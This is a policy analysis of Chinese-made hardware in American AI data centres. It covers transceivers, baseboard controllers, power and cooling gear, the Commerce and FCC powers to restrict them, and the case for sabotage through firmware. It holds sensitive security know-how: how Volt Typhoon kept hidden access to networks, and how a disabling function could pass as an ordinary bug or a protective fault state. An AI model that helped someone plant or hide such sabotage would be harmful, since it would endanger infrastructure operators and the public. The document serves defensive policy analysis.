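# Foreign-exposed hardware in data centres: the sabotage risk and the Commerce Department's power to restrict it

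## What is inside an AI data centre, and who can restrict it

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of the computers that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Most of the public argument about these sites and China has been about which chips American firms may sell abroad, and to whom. But American data centres also contain a good deal of equipment made by Chinese companies, and some officials and analysts in Washington have more recently begun to worry that Beijing could order one of those companies to shut its equipment off or tamper with how it works.

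Foreign-exposed hardware is equipment designed, made or supplied by a company that a foreign adversary government can direct, or still updated or serviced by one. "Foreign adversary" is a legal term, and the Commerce Department keeps the list, which includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The definition depends on who can direct the company, so it covers hardware from a Chinese firm's factory in a third country.

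### The equipment, function by function

| Function | Main equipment | What it does | Runs firmware? | Are Chinese firms significant suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Servers, AI chips, storage | Trains and runs the models | Yes | Little in leading AI chips, more in basic chips |
| Networking | Switches, optical transceivers, fibre | Moves data between machines | Yes, apart from the fibre | Yes, dominant in transceivers |
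| Server management | Baseboard management controllers | Lets staff monitor and control servers remotely | Yes | Unclear |
| Power | Transformers, switchgear, batteries, inverters | Brings in, distributes and backs up electricity | Inverters and battery controls do, a basic transformer does not | Yes |
| Cooling | Pumps, chillers, liquid-cooling units | Carries heat away | Yes, in the controllers | Yes, beside Taiwanese firms |
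| Building controls | Sensors, alarms, door locks, controllers | Runs the building itself | Mostly | Unclear |

Firmware is the low-level software that a device stores in its own memory and needs to work. A familiar example is the program that starts a personal computer before Windows appears. A maker can usually change firmware after the sale by issuing an update, and owners have good reason to install updates because they fix bugs and security holes. So the buyer of a device with firmware, unlike the buyer of a copper pipe, continues to depend on its maker.

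An AI data centre does its computing in rack-mounted servers. Most of the site's value is in the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic for AI models, and American designers lead that market. China's role is in less advanced chips. In *Chained to China* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned of a coming surge in Chinese production of "foundational" semiconductors, the basic chips that most electronic devices need. The commission fears that overcapacity could drive other producers out of business. This forecast concerns future dependence and does not show how many Chinese chips are in AI servers today.

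Servers also carry a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It is typically part of the main board, and according to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* it collects readings such as temperature, voltage, humidity and fan speed. CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that work separately from the server's operating system and allow remote control "even when the system is shut down". An engineer in another state can restart a dead server or replace its firmware. NSA (2023), a National Security Agency press release on the same guidance, adds that management software lets administrators handle large numbers of servers this way. In it, the agency's technical director for cybersecurity called the firmware in these controllers "highly privileged".

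AI servers, including NVIDIA's DGX H100 systems, also rely on baseboard management controllers (BMCs). According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, one widely used BMC firmware comes from American Megatrends, a US company. The firmware's origin does not establish who makes the controller chips or who assembles the boards around them.

An optical transceiver is a small plug-in module that turns electronic signals into light and back again. *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*, Quinn's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that at the data rates of a modern AI cluster, a signal in a copper wire blurs and each symbol starts to interfere with the next. Light in a glass fibre avoids this problem, but an optical module draws roughly a hundred times as much power as a one-metre passive copper cable, so engineers mostly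 use copper within a rack and fibre between racks. The transceiver plugs into the switch (the box that routes traffic for the rack's GPUs), and the fibre plugs into the transceiver. The module contains a laser, a signal-processing chip, a photodetector for the incoming light, and a microcontroller that runs the firmware, sets the laser and exchanges messages with the switch.

*China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 of these modules. Without them, the chips "literally could just sit there", according to John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. Miller has an interest in making this argument because his group is lobbying against restrictions,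 but he is right that the chips are no use without the modules.

This is also where China's position is strongest. Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America's multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026) estimates that Chinese firms supply roughly two thirds of all units worldwide. The market leader, Zhongji Innolight, has 27% of the world market for data-centre transceivers, according to other Counterpoint figures in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in August 2026. These figures are global, and the Chinese share inside American data centres could differ. The Foundation for American Innovation says that Innolight and a second Chinese firm, Eoptolink, supply most of the high-speed modules there.

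A data centre's power equipment includes transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming electricity to suit the site, switchgear, which distributes it safely, and batteries, which carry the load if the supply fails. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University puts China's share of US imports at up to 30% for certain categories of transformers and switchgear, and at more than 40% for batteries, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Ameryka chce wygrać wyścig o AI*, from the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. These are shares of imports, and American factories also supply part of the market. US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie data in InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report. According to the same report, executives of US utilities found in January 2026 that half the transformers in one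 Chinese factory were bound for the United States and carried American companies' badges, so a count by brand could miss Chinese equipment.

Inverters, which turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses, belong to the same group. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* describes them as a key part of the electricity infrastructure that AI data centres need. Unlike a plain transformer, a modern inverter contains a computer.

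Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Bank of America estimates that one AI rack could draw more than 1.5 megawatts by the end of 2030, nearly a hundred times as much as a conventional rack. It expects 70% of new AI data-centre installations to use liquid cooling by then, up from about 30% now. China Money Network's *China’s Role in the Trillion-Dollar Data Center Boom* (2026) includes both forecasts and lists China's Shenzhen Envicool among the suppliers that are profiting, alongside Taiwan's Delta, Asia Vital Components and Auras, but gives no market shares. Public figures on Chinese suppliers are even scarcer for building controls, the sensors and controllers that run doors, alarms and air handling.

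### Why AI sites matter more than ordinary server rooms

The largest AI data centres are far bigger than a company's server room, whose loss for a day would cut off the firm's email and perhaps its payroll. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 gigawatts, which InfoCom equates to the needs of a million households. S&P Global put the power demand of all American data centres at 62 gigawatts in March 2026 and expects 152 gigawatts in 2030, according to Rzeczpospolita. Abilene's draw would equal about 2% of the March total.

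By April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had committed more than $650 billion for that year. Jiang's *China quietly profits from US AI boom despite Washington’s tech curbs* puts the data-centre projects planned or under way in the United States at roughly $2 trillion, and McKinsey expects nearly $7 trillion of investment worldwide by 2030.

A handful of hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, account for much of this spending. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft alone is building 35 data centres around the United States and plans 134 more. Companies that build at that pace tend to buy in bulk and reuse designs that work, so the same transceiver model or firmware version, along with any fault in it, can end up at many sites.

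The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended agreements between the Defense Department and cloud providers that would guarantee the military priority access to computing in a national emergency. This implies that planners expect the military to rely partly on commercial computers when it fights. Civilian agencies depend on commercial AI too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that many still use Claude, the model from the AI company Anthropic, even after the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of the model.

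On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, an attack described at the start of Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The attack suggests that a government at war may consider a cloud provider's buildings acceptable targets, but it is not evidence that anyone could do the same damage through firmware.

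### The agencies, and the two directions of control

The Commerce Department is the federal department for trade and industry. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls and, since 2022, has also housed a programme that reviews technology entering the country. The programme covers information and communications technology and services (ICTS), a legal category that includes hardware, software and services such as updates. In 2024 Commerce moved the programme's rules into BIS's part of the federal regulations, a procedural change reported in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Info tech and comms services (ICTS) at Commerce moved to BIS*.

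A dedicated office, OICTS, runs the programme. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS)*, the office's authority comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and Executive Order 13873 of May 2019. IEEPA lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The order lets the commerce secretary prohibit an ICTS transaction, or attach conditions to it, if it poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk. The office can open an investigation on its own initiative or when another agency refers a case.

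The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the telecommunications industry and has authority over any device that emits radio-frequency energy. Quinn explains that this includes data-centre transceivers, because fast digital electronics emit such energy as a side effect. A 2021 law bars the FCC from authorising equipment on its Covered List, a register of products that the government judges a national security risk, and new models cannot be sold without authorisation. The FCC has used the list against several kinds of foreign hardware and is drafting a similar measure for new Chinese transceivers. This power applies when equipment needs approval, whereas Commerce's ICTS power extends, at least on paper, to the continued use and servicing of equipment already installed.

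In August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign components in the power grid, and the Energy Department can now also forbid certain deals in foreign grid technology or attach conditions to them, according to wallstreet-online's *Amerikas KI-Boom hat ein gefährliches China-Problem*. According to Rzeczpospolita, the order also covers selected data-centre equipment.

All these powers restrict imports, or the use of foreign equipment inside the country. Export controls instead keep American technology from rivals. People can easily confuse the two because BIS handles both. The interim rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 is an export control. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it limits sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres overseas, so that companies from countries of concern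 cannot train advanced models on them. Commerce based that rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whereas its power over incoming ICTS depends on a declared emergency.

### What the AI Action Plan asks for

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, contains a chapter on building data centres, chip factories and power plants faster, mostly by loosening environmental permit rules. The chapter includes a condition that nobody should build this infrastructure with "any adversarial technology that could undermine U.S. AI dominance".

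The White House recommends that the AI computing stack, meaning the layers of hardware and software on which AI runs, consist of American products. It also recommends that the infrastructure supporting AI development, such as energy and telecommunications, be "free from foreign adversary information and communications technology and services", including software and "relevant hardware".

That aim is broad, and the plan provides very few means of carrying it out. The White House did not define "relevant", so it is unclear whether a Chinese transformer with no electronics would count, or an American cooling unit with a Chinese controller. It also did not assign the job to a named agency or set a date. The plan's contents are nonbinding policy goals, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025).

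Making the goal an obligation would take a regulation. Another law firm, Steptoe, expected BIS to issue one through the ICTS rules, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. Commerce drafted a measure to restrict the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centres. Lawfare reports that the administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing a few months after a confrontation over rare earths.

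## The sabotage argument, premise by premise

Any rule that puts the AI Action Plan into force will need a test for which equipment counts as a foreign adversary's. Commerce already has one for its ICTS power. That test is whether the person or company that designed, developed, made or supplied the technology has a certain kind of tie to an adversary government. *§ 791.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists these ties.

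### Which equipment counts as foreign-exposed

Anyone who acts on an adversary government's orders counts, wherever they are, and so does anyone who takes direction from a person or company that the government controls or mostly finances. Citizens and residents of an adversary country count unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents. A company counts if it has its headquarters, main place of business or registration in an adversary country, or, wherever it is based, if any of these people or firms has the power to decide important matters in it. That power can come from a majority or "dominant minority" of the votes, board seats, a contract or an informal arrangement, even if nobody has ever used it.

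This is broader than the set of companies that Beijing can actually push around. A firm in Shenzhen qualifies by its address alone, and Commerce does not have to show that anyone in the Chinese government has ever given it an order. Some cases are much less clear:

- A part that a Chinese firm designs and a factory in Vietnam assembles counts, because design is enough.
- An American-branded server with a Chinese chip inside is harder. The chip counts. Whether the whole server does depends on how Commerce reads its power over deals that "involve" such technology, and on a generous reading a great many American servers would qualify. For security, the chip's job matters more than its presence, since a chip that runs the baseboard management controller gives its maker far more than one that regulates voltage.
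- An American company that split from a Chinese one could fall on either side. TP-Link Systems, a router maker in California, separated from its Chinese parent in 2024. It told the Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper that it is independently owned, with software that Americans manage, and that any suggestion of foreign control is "categorically false". Even if its ownership is as it describes, the definition also covers informal arrangements, and developers who live in China count as persons in their own right. So Commerce would have to look at who writes the code as well as who holds the shares.
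- A Western company's part made in China counts too, because the factory is normally a company under Chinese law, even when the Western firm owns it. But if the Western firm writes the firmware and issues the updates, the remaining danger is mostly that someone tampers with the part in the factory.

A company can be exposed to China without being Chinese-owned. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers and racks for American companies, is Taiwanese, and Taiwan is not on Commerce's list, but the company has long had a large presence in China. David Feith used Foxconn in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, to argue that a company's nationality is not enough to determine whether it is exposed. Under Commerce's definition, equipment from Foxconn's factories in China would count, but an identical rack from its factories elsewhere might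 not.

The FCC's equipment rules are stricter than Commerce's about shareholdings. A 10% stake is enough to fail the FCC's ownership test, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 2.902*, so an American firm with a passive Chinese shareholder at 12% could fail that test and pass Commerce's. In August 2026 it was still unclear which companies the FCC's draft on transceivers would treat as Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*.

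### Sabotage, and the dangers that people confuse with it

In this argument, sabotage means using access to installed equipment to stop it or make it malfunction. In Washington, it is usually listed with other dangers. The FCC's measure is meant to keep Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. In *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America’s AI Data Centers*, an opinion piece supporting the ban, former FCC adviser Evan Swarztrauber warns that China could disrupt communications, withhold support and replacement parts, or cut off new supply. A remedy for one of these dangers can be useless against another, or make it worse.

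The main defences against espionage are encrypting data and monitoring what leaves the building. They do little against sabotage, because a saboteur, unlike a spy, wants the equipment to stop working. A transceiver that carries only encrypted traffic reveals little to its maker, but the maker might still be able to switch it off.

Beijing could cut off supply without access to the data centre, by forbidding exports. The installed machines would keep running until they wore out. It could do this with plain glass fibre as easily as with anything that contains a computer. The remedy is stockpiles and second suppliers. A ban on Chinese parts encourages other suppliers, but it also causes the loss of supply it is meant to guard against, though on a timetable that Washington chooses.

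All firmware also has accidental flaws, whatever the nationality of the manufacturer, and anyone who finds one can exploit it. Operators need to install the manufacturer's fixes quickly, but the update channel is also the most obvious route for sabotage. An operator who refuses a Chinese vendor's updates blocks that route but leaves known flaws open to other attackers.

The operator can protect against sabotage itself only by removing the equipment or cutting off the supplier's access to it. An import ban on new models leaves installed equipment in place and the supplier's access unchanged.

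U.S. Department of Commerce (2021), the rule that set up the ICTS programme, also distinguished between two things an adversary could do: shut down "critical networks or functions at key times", or leave a system running and alter the data that passes through it. Most public discussion of AI data centres is about the shutdown.

### The five premises

The case for restricting a component because of sabotage runs as follows:

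1. The supplier keeps a path into the equipment after installation.
2. The supplier's government can compel it to use that path.
3. The government would want to do so in a crisis.
4. The damage would be large and hard to repair quickly.
5. Operators would not find the path beforehand.

All five premises have to be true of the same piece of equipment. A plain transformer may take a long time to replace, but it has no electronics for its maker to access. A temperature sensor may accept updates from China, but losing it may be only a nuisance. Combining the access to one device with the damage from losing another doesn't show that either is dangerous.

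### Does the supplier keep a path in?

Firmware updates are the main reason to think so. Swarztrauber says that compromised firmware could degrade or disable a transceiver's optical links. In 2021, Commerce included software updates and repairs in its definition of an ICTS transaction because it was already worried that they could create an opportunity for an adversary.

Feith adds the example of Deye, a Chinese inverter maker that remotely disabled equipment installed abroad during a commercial dispute in 2024. Feith also points to American cryptocurrency mines, which are warehouses of computers much like data centres. Almost all of them rely on Chinese-made machines, and the Senate Intelligence Committee has warned that operators in China can control some of them remotely.

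None of this comes from an AI data centre. A hyperscaler is a very different customer from the owner of a solar installation because it can test an update, install it with its own staff, and keep the device off the public internet. The manufacturer may therefore be unable to reach a device even if it accepts updates.

The usual reply is that the path need not be a live connection. A hidden function could ship with the device and activate on a set date or signal, or it could arrive in an update that the operator installs willingly. This is a fair point, but such sabotage is harder, because the saboteur has to plant the function in advance and get the trigger to work inside a network it may never have seen.

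A more damaging objection is that China's hackers haven't needed Chinese hardware. Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored Chinese group that broke into American infrastructure companies, commonly got in through flaws in networking products from Fortinet, Ivanti, NETGEAR, Citrix and Cisco, according to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. All five are American companies, so a ban on Chinese equipment would have left those flaws in place.

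Commerce conceded in 2021 that attacks can come from outside, but held that an adversary's own products in the network "greatly" increase the risk, without estimating by how much. The claim is plausible, since a supplier with its own way in can skip the months of searching for a flaw and stealing passwords. But removing Chinese hardware would still leave the harder route open, so the gain is only the difference between the two routes, which will be large for some components and close to nothing for others.

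### Can Beijing compel the company?

People who answer yes nearly always cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 10 allows them to work abroad as well as at home, and Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and premises. People who obstruct them face up to fifteen days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

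Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, saw this as a move from "defense" to "offense". China's earlier Counterespionage Law mostly obliged people to help stop foreign spies, whereas the new law obliges them to help China's own spies. Tanner, a specialist on Chinese law enforcement, found no clause that lets anyone refuse. The new law also leaves "obstruct" undefined, so a company cannot tell whether declining to help is itself an offence.

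The text also offers some support for the other side. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, and Article 27 lets anyone report an agency that exceeds its powers. Tanner also noticed that the drafters removed "enterprises" from the May 2017 draft's list of those who must help. He doubted that this helped companies much, because "organizations" stayed in and officials could still approach staff as citizens.

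The sharpest dispute was over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) contrasts the wording of Article 7 with the claim, made in Huawei's defence, that Chinese law does not authorise the government to make telecoms firms install backdoors (hidden routes into a system). Huawei's lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that the law does not compel "malicious activities" and that such an order would breach the constitution's protection of privacy. The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed their opinion and broadly agreed, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, but Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, read both and concluded that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor.

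Other lawyers rejected the defence. The Financial Times quoted Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, who called it "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of Huawei's duty to cooperate. Wang Congwei, of the Beijing firm Jingshi, said that Huawei "cannot refuse".

Nearly all of this argument concerns data rather than sabotage. Article 2 describes intelligence work as informing the state's decisions and helping it to head off risks to national security. Breaking a foreign company's machines is not obviously part of that, and no article mentions disabling equipment. One could stretch the law to cover sabotage, since Tanner notes that it never defines "intelligence", but it is weaker evidence for this premise than its constant citation in Washington suggests. Later attempts to narrow the law also concern data. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data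 Security Law* found that the draft would put requests for private companies' data through "strict approval procedures". Those might protect a customer's files, but they would not apply to an order to disable equipment.

The better support for the premise is political. A Chinese company that received an order from the security services during a war could not appeal to an independent court, and its managers and their families live in China. The state has also sometimes acted without legal authority. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* lists the "extra-legal renditions" of Hong Kong booksellers among Beijing's punishments for people who embarrassed it. So the government could probably compel a supplier based in China, whatever the 2017 law means. It is much less certain that Beijing could compel an American spin-off whose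 engineers and signing keys (the codes that mark an update as genuine) are in California.

### Would Beijing want to?

The best evidence of intent comes from the hacking group Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI announced that the group had compromised several infrastructure organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam. The hackers' choice of targets and their behaviour did not fit ordinary spying, so CISA and its partners judged with high confidence that they were getting into position to disrupt physical systems later.

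They studied an organisation and its staff, broke in through a firewall or similar device, and obtained an administrator's password. They then copied the database that holds the passwords for the whole network and cracked it on their own machines. After that they did little except return occasionally to check that the passwords still worked. In one case they probably copied the database from three servers over four years, and in some networks they had kept a foothold for at least five years. A few intrusions gave them access to physical controls, which the agencies say they could have used, for example, to manipulate the heating and cooling in server rooms.

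TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, described a strategic shift in Chinese cyber activity from espionage towards preparing for disruption. In their 2024 threat assessment, which CISA quotes, American intelligence agencies said that if Beijing thought a major conflict with the United States was imminent, it would consider cyber attacks on infrastructure to slow decisions in Washington, cause panic and interfere with troop movements. Krejsa (2025), in testimony to the House, said that Xi Jinping had reportedly told the Chinese military to be ready to exploit the weaknesses of the American grid in a conflict. These are the judgements of one side's officials and analysts, but the intrusions are well documented. Feith also cites a count by the research firm Strider of more than 2,700 Chinese papers on grid vulnerabilities. This evidence is weaker, because engineers also study vulnerabilities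 to fix them.

Swarztrauber takes Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, as proof that America's enemies know how much its forces rely on AI and will act on that knowledge. But Iran was already in an open war, so its strikes may not show how China would act.

China would also have a lot to lose. The transceiver maker Zhongji Innolight earns 90% of its revenue outside China, according to a Foundation for American Innovation figure in the Indian Express report. The prospect of an FCC ban alone set off a $19.1 billion sell-off in Chinese optical suppliers (Li, 2026, *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*). A proven case of sabotage would do far more damage, which would hardly be limited to optics or the United States. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in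 The Cipher Brief, argues that the law has already had a milder effect of this kind by leading foreign governments to scrutinise Chinese companies in general.

A hidden switch also works only once, because operators everywhere would then look for others like it and remove the equipment. Beijing could not be sure the switch would work, since it could hardly test the switch on a live American site without revealing it.

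Both considerations weigh heavily in peacetime or a tariff dispute, but much less in a war over Taiwan, when most trade with the United States would probably have stopped anyway and there would be no later occasion to save the switches for. If Beijing has such switches, it would probably leave them dormant for years and then use many at once. Volt Typhoon's long periods of inactivity fit that pattern, but they would fit equally well if Beijing never intended to act.

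Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Alper that while Washington tries to escape Beijing's hold over rare earths, it is letting Beijing "acquire new areas of leverage over the US economy", including data centres and AI. Beijing uses its leverage over rare earths openly. It announces a restriction, sees what it gets in return, and lifts it. A secret switch is poorly suited to this, because threatening to use it would reveal that it exists. Pottinger's point is a good reason to fear dependence on Chinese supply, but a weaker reason to fear sabotage.

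### How bad would the damage be?

Feith told Alper that American data centres could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". His testimony describes a scenario in which, during a crisis over Taiwan, compromised Chinese equipment inside large data centres shifts their electrical load so fast that the grid becomes unstable across twenty states.

His evidence is an accident on 22 July 2026, when a routine fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load to switch from the grid to backup generators. Voltage and frequency swung as far away as Chicago. An attacker with simultaneous access to enough inverters, batteries or backup power systems could try to cause the same effect deliberately, and perhaps time repeated switching to make the swings grow.

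The accident is also evidence against him, because operators steadied the grid and nobody lost power. The load was equal to that of three sites the size of OpenAI's in Abilene, or about 6% of S&P Global's figure for all American data centres. To cause a worse result, an attacker would have to control equipment at many sites close together and trigger it with the same signal. This may be possible, since hyperscalers reuse their designs. But nobody has published how much of that power equipment is Chinese, or how much of it anyone could reach from outside.

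The other kind of damage is to the computing itself, and its severity depends on how long repairs take. If a bad command merely stops a device, engineers may be able to restore it within hours or days by reloading its firmware. If the command ruins the hardware, they need replacements, and the largest transceiver manufacturers are the companies that would have caused the failure. Swarztrauber, who wants the ban, admits that Western suppliers cannot replace the Chinese volume overnight. A large cluster needs thousands of transceivers, so a site that lost most of them could be down for a long time.

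Even then, the harm depends on what the site was doing. Losing a month of training would cost a company a lot of money but do the country little harm. Losing a single day of service could be serious for a military command using the same cloud region in the first days of a war. Commerce had this in mind in 2021 when it warned that an adversary could strike selectively, at one company or one important function, and disguise the source.

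An attacker could also target a data centre's electricity supply, especially abroad. Baker Institute (2025), a paper from the Texas think tank on AI and power grids, reports that entities with links to China are in a position to influence grids and 147 power plants across Southeast Asia, and describes an acute threat of espionage and coercion through hardware. The count of plants shows where China has an opportunity, but does not show that anyone has gained control of the equipment. No American rule about the contents of a server would affect that opportunity.

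### Would operators find the path first?

Commerce assumed in 2021 that private buyers often would not find vulnerabilities in an adversary's products. It said these vulnerabilities may be "resistant to detection", and that they are very costly or even impossible to repair once found. Volt Typhoon's case supports this assumption, because the group stayed inside some networks for five years even though the victims had strong reasons to look for intruders.

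However, CISA noted that some of those victims were small organisations with limited security staff. Amazon and Microsoft have the staff to take hardware apart, examine its firmware and monitor its traffic, and a strong commercial reason to do so. A hidden function is also easier to find in every unit of a popular transceiver than in a single server, because any researcher can buy the transceiver, and a single discovery would expose the whole product line.

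Inspection has two weaknesses, though. First, it covers only the version that the engineers examined, and the next update may change the code. TP-Link assured Alper that American experts had rigorously tested its code, but even if that is true, their tests cannot cover later updates. Second, a careful saboteur would leave an ordinary-looking programming error that its own people knew how to exploit, rather than anything that looked like a switch. Investigators who found the error could not easily prove intent, and the manufacturer would apologise and issue a fix.

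A more basic difficulty is that some owners may not know whose equipment they have, because some Chinese-made transformers carry American companies' badges. That may be why Feith asks for "greater visibility into the installed base", meaning a better record of what is already inside these buildings.

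## Which components could be remotely disabled

An owner with a complete inventory would still have to decide which entries to worry about. Four questions sort most of them:

1. Does the part run code that somebody can change?
2. Can a signal from outside the building reach it?
3. What stops working if it fails?
4. How fast can staff replace it?

Outside access is the hardest of these to judge from a product sheet, because it depends on how the operator has connected the equipment. The same battery controller might have a permanent connection to its maker in one building and none in another. A disabling signal can also arrive indirectly, in a maker's update that staff install themselves.

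This test can miss a function hidden in a part at the factory. The part could look safe on the first two questions and still fail on a date its maker chose. In that case, the only useful questions for an operator are how much would stop and how long the repair would take.

### What the firmware in a transceiver does

Policymakers in Washington argue most about optical transceivers, and engineers have published a good deal about how they work. A transceiver's signal processor cleans up the electrical signal, which degrades on its short path from the switch, and uses roughly half the module's power, according to ChinaTalk. The microcontroller that runs the firmware can cut the link or fill it with errors by turning off the laser or misconfiguring the signal processor, without needing to read any traffic.

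The module plugs into a piece of equipment called the host, usually a switch or a server's network card. The two communicate under a standard called the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS), which the industry body OIF maintains. According to OIF's *CMIS* (2025), they use a two-wire connection that the host controls. Over this connection, the host reads and writes a small area of the module's memory, 256 bytes at a time. The module responds to these requests, and it can start an exchange only by raising an alert on a few fixed-purpose pins.

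The transceiver has no internet connection of its own, so anyone who wants to change its settings or code, including its maker, has to go through the host.

### Who can change the firmware

There was no standard way to update a module's firmware until CMIS introduced one in 2019. Lim and Forsythe (2024), engineers at the component makers Lumentum and TE Connectivity, explain the method in their seminar *CMIS Command Data Block (CDB)*. A module keeps at least two copies of its firmware and runs one of them. The host sends the new version in blocks to overwrite the idle copy, which can take about an hour. It then switches the module to the new version, and finally makes it the default at every restart. Lim and Forsythe advise operators to check that traffic is flowing without alarms before taking the last step.

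Updating a module's firmware has become routine. *Add ability to flash modules' firmware* (Ratson, 2024) proposed a command for Linux, the operating system on many switches and servers, that updates any module that follows the standard, whoever made it. The switch maker Arista lets customers update modules without unplugging them, and on some models without interrupting traffic. According to a demonstration by OIF (2025), makers release module firmware separately from the switch's software. An operator who buys modules from four companies therefore has four extra sources of updates to check.

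The operator's staff therefore decide whether and when to install an update, and the maker decides what is in it. A Chinese maker cannot sabotage an American data centre by pushing a bad update into it when a crisis breaks out. It would have to supply the update earlier, get the operator to accept it, and rely on code that does nothing suspicious until later.

Digital signatures don't change this much. The 2019 procedure left signatures and encryption to each module maker, because, as Lim and Forsythe recall, the makers of host equipment simply wanted to pass the file along without processing it. Version 5.3 of the standard added commands for checking certificates and signatures. Irrational Analysis, in *[Market Memo] Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban*, cites the signed-key system in version 5.4 as one of several barriers that malware in a transceiver would have to defeat. (The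 newsletter's author is heavily invested in semiconductors.)

But a signature only proves who issued a file. It is a good defence against a criminal who imitates Innolight, but it would not stop sabotage that Beijing ordered Innolight to carry out, because the file would carry Innolight's genuine signature. A certificate proving that a module came from Innolight has the same limit.

### What operators can see and block

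Operators can use the host to read the module's maker, serial number, temperature and voltage, as well as lost-signal alarms. They can turn off the module's laser output, mute the signal it passes to the switch, reset it, or cut its power. They can also refuse an update, or try it on a few dozen modules and wait before installing it on the rest.

Most of this information comes from the module itself, though. If the firmware reports that it is version 3.2, the host cannot verify this independently. Lim and Forsythe note that some makers, for security reasons, do not let the host read the installed firmware. Operators of those modules cannot compare the installed code with the file the maker supplied.

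An operator can stop a misbehaving module, which would help against an attack on the switch, but has no command that forces a dead module to carry traffic, although a reset may revive it. OIF's version 5.3 specification includes a fault state in which a module protects itself and its surroundings from damage, for example when its temperature control fails. The maker decides exactly what triggers that state, and the module then responds only to a reset or a power cycle. A module can therefore shut itself down without breaking the standard, and an investigator would have trouble telling a deliberate shutdown from a protective one.

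A disabling function can even have a legitimate purpose. A patent reproduced by USPTO.report describes a transceiver whose control chip switches the module off when the host finds that the module did not come from an authorised vendor. The patent shows that engineers considered this for commercial reasons, but not whether anyone sells such a module.

The most useful real case is an accident. Cisco (2017) told customers that a firmware fault in one supplier's component could make some of its 100-gigabit modules fail the host's identity check. A software patch on the host solved the problem on one family of routers, but customers had to replace the modules on a switch line card. Only a limited quantity had the fault, but the case shows that bad firmware from a single supplier can put modules out of use.

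### Swarztrauber against ChinaTalk

Swarztrauber bases his case for a ban on the claims that a maker's firmware can change after installation and that compromised firmware could degrade or disable optical links. ChinaTalk mostly agrees with him about the device itself, but it opposes the broader reasoning behind the ban and calls the FCC's cybersecurity logic "real but far narrower than the rule suggests".

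ChinaTalk assesses the three harms that officials described to Reuters. It rejects data theft because hyperscalers encrypt traffic before it reaches the module. Microsoft, for example, says it encrypts all traffic within and between its Azure cloud regions by default. A compromised module could scramble the data passing through it but could not read, store or redirect that data. Installing malware on the host would require an existing bug in the switch software that reads the module's memory, and ChinaTalk says nobody has ever documented this for a transceiver. ChinaTalk accepts that the third harm, disruption of service, is possible.

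Disruption is also the only technical harm that Swarztrauber attributes to the modules' firmware. ChinaTalk's disagreement is really with the FCC, which warned in a July 2026 fact sheet that compromised components could "access, store, disrupt, and/or misroute U.S. communications" but gave no example.

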